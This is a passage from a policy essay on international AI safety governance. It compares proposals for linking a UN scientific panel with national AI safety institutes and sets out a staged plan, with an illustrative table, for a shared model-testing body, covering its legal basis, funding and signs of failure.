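Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to use its strength in bringing governments together. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might weaken the content on risk without gaining political support, but the UN set up roughly that kind of process. The other track they proposed, a yearly report by independent scientists, continues as the International AI Safety Report. They suggest linking the two tracks through memoranda of understanding, shared advisers and observer seats. These arrangements would work equally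 well between the UN Panel and a network of testers.

Camelli and de Mooij of New York University come closest to a plan for common measurement. Their first annex would set shared risk categories, a common testing framework and disclosure rules. They propose six months to settle the scope, a year of expert discussions and six months to negotiate a text, supported by a light secretariat. They describe the UN Panel as collecting safety data and defining evaluation protocols, but its mandate is only to analyse existing research. Unless the General Assembly widens that mandate when it reviews the Panel, the institutes would have to supply the protocols and the data.

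### A staged design

These pieces fit together reasonably well if the institutes start first and the legal texts follow. The dates and sums below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Legal basis | Money | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | The Network's institutes run one fixed set of tests on every major released model, and all test the same model twice a year | Memorandum between institutes | Their own budgets | Institutes still get different scores for the same model and can't explain why |
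| Year 2 | A small coordinating centre opens, other states can join, and the UN Panel reviews the results | Memorandum between governments, contracts with companies | Pooled gifts of about $10 million, with no donor giving over a quarter | No new state joins, or a company ends access after a bad result and keeps its standing |
| From year 3 | Members pay dues, and developers must admit testers before release | Financing protocol and national laws | Dues and a levy, up to $100 million | Testing stops when a large payer leaves or pays late |
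| A date fixed in year 2 | Governments open talks on limits | Framework convention or separate treaty | Governments' own budgets | The date passes and governments ask for more measurements instead |

The first stage could begin within weeks, because the institutes already have a manual and need no new powers to test released models. Before anyone paid for a headquarters, this stage would also show whether several institutes can measure the same thing. If they cannot, a larger budget would only produce more figures that nobody could compare.

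A memorandum can cover shared methods, staff exchanges and publishing results. It cannot require a state to pay or a company to give access to an unreleased model, so those duties need a treaty and national laws. Having these in place by the third year is optimistic, since EMEP had run for a decade before its financing protocol took effect. The pooled gifts might therefore have to last much longer than planned, and the centre should be small enough to survive on them.

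A Chinese institute could run the year 1 tests on downloadable models and publish its scores without joining the monitoring body. If no Chinese institute has done so by the end of year 2, the body could still be useful to its members, but they should stop describing it as global.

The body's own staff should not decide whether a stage has failed, since they would be judging their own jobs. The founding memorandum could give that task to outside reviewers and end the funding after two years unless the members vote to continue. A government that wanted to keep measuring without discussing limits would then at least have to say so openly.
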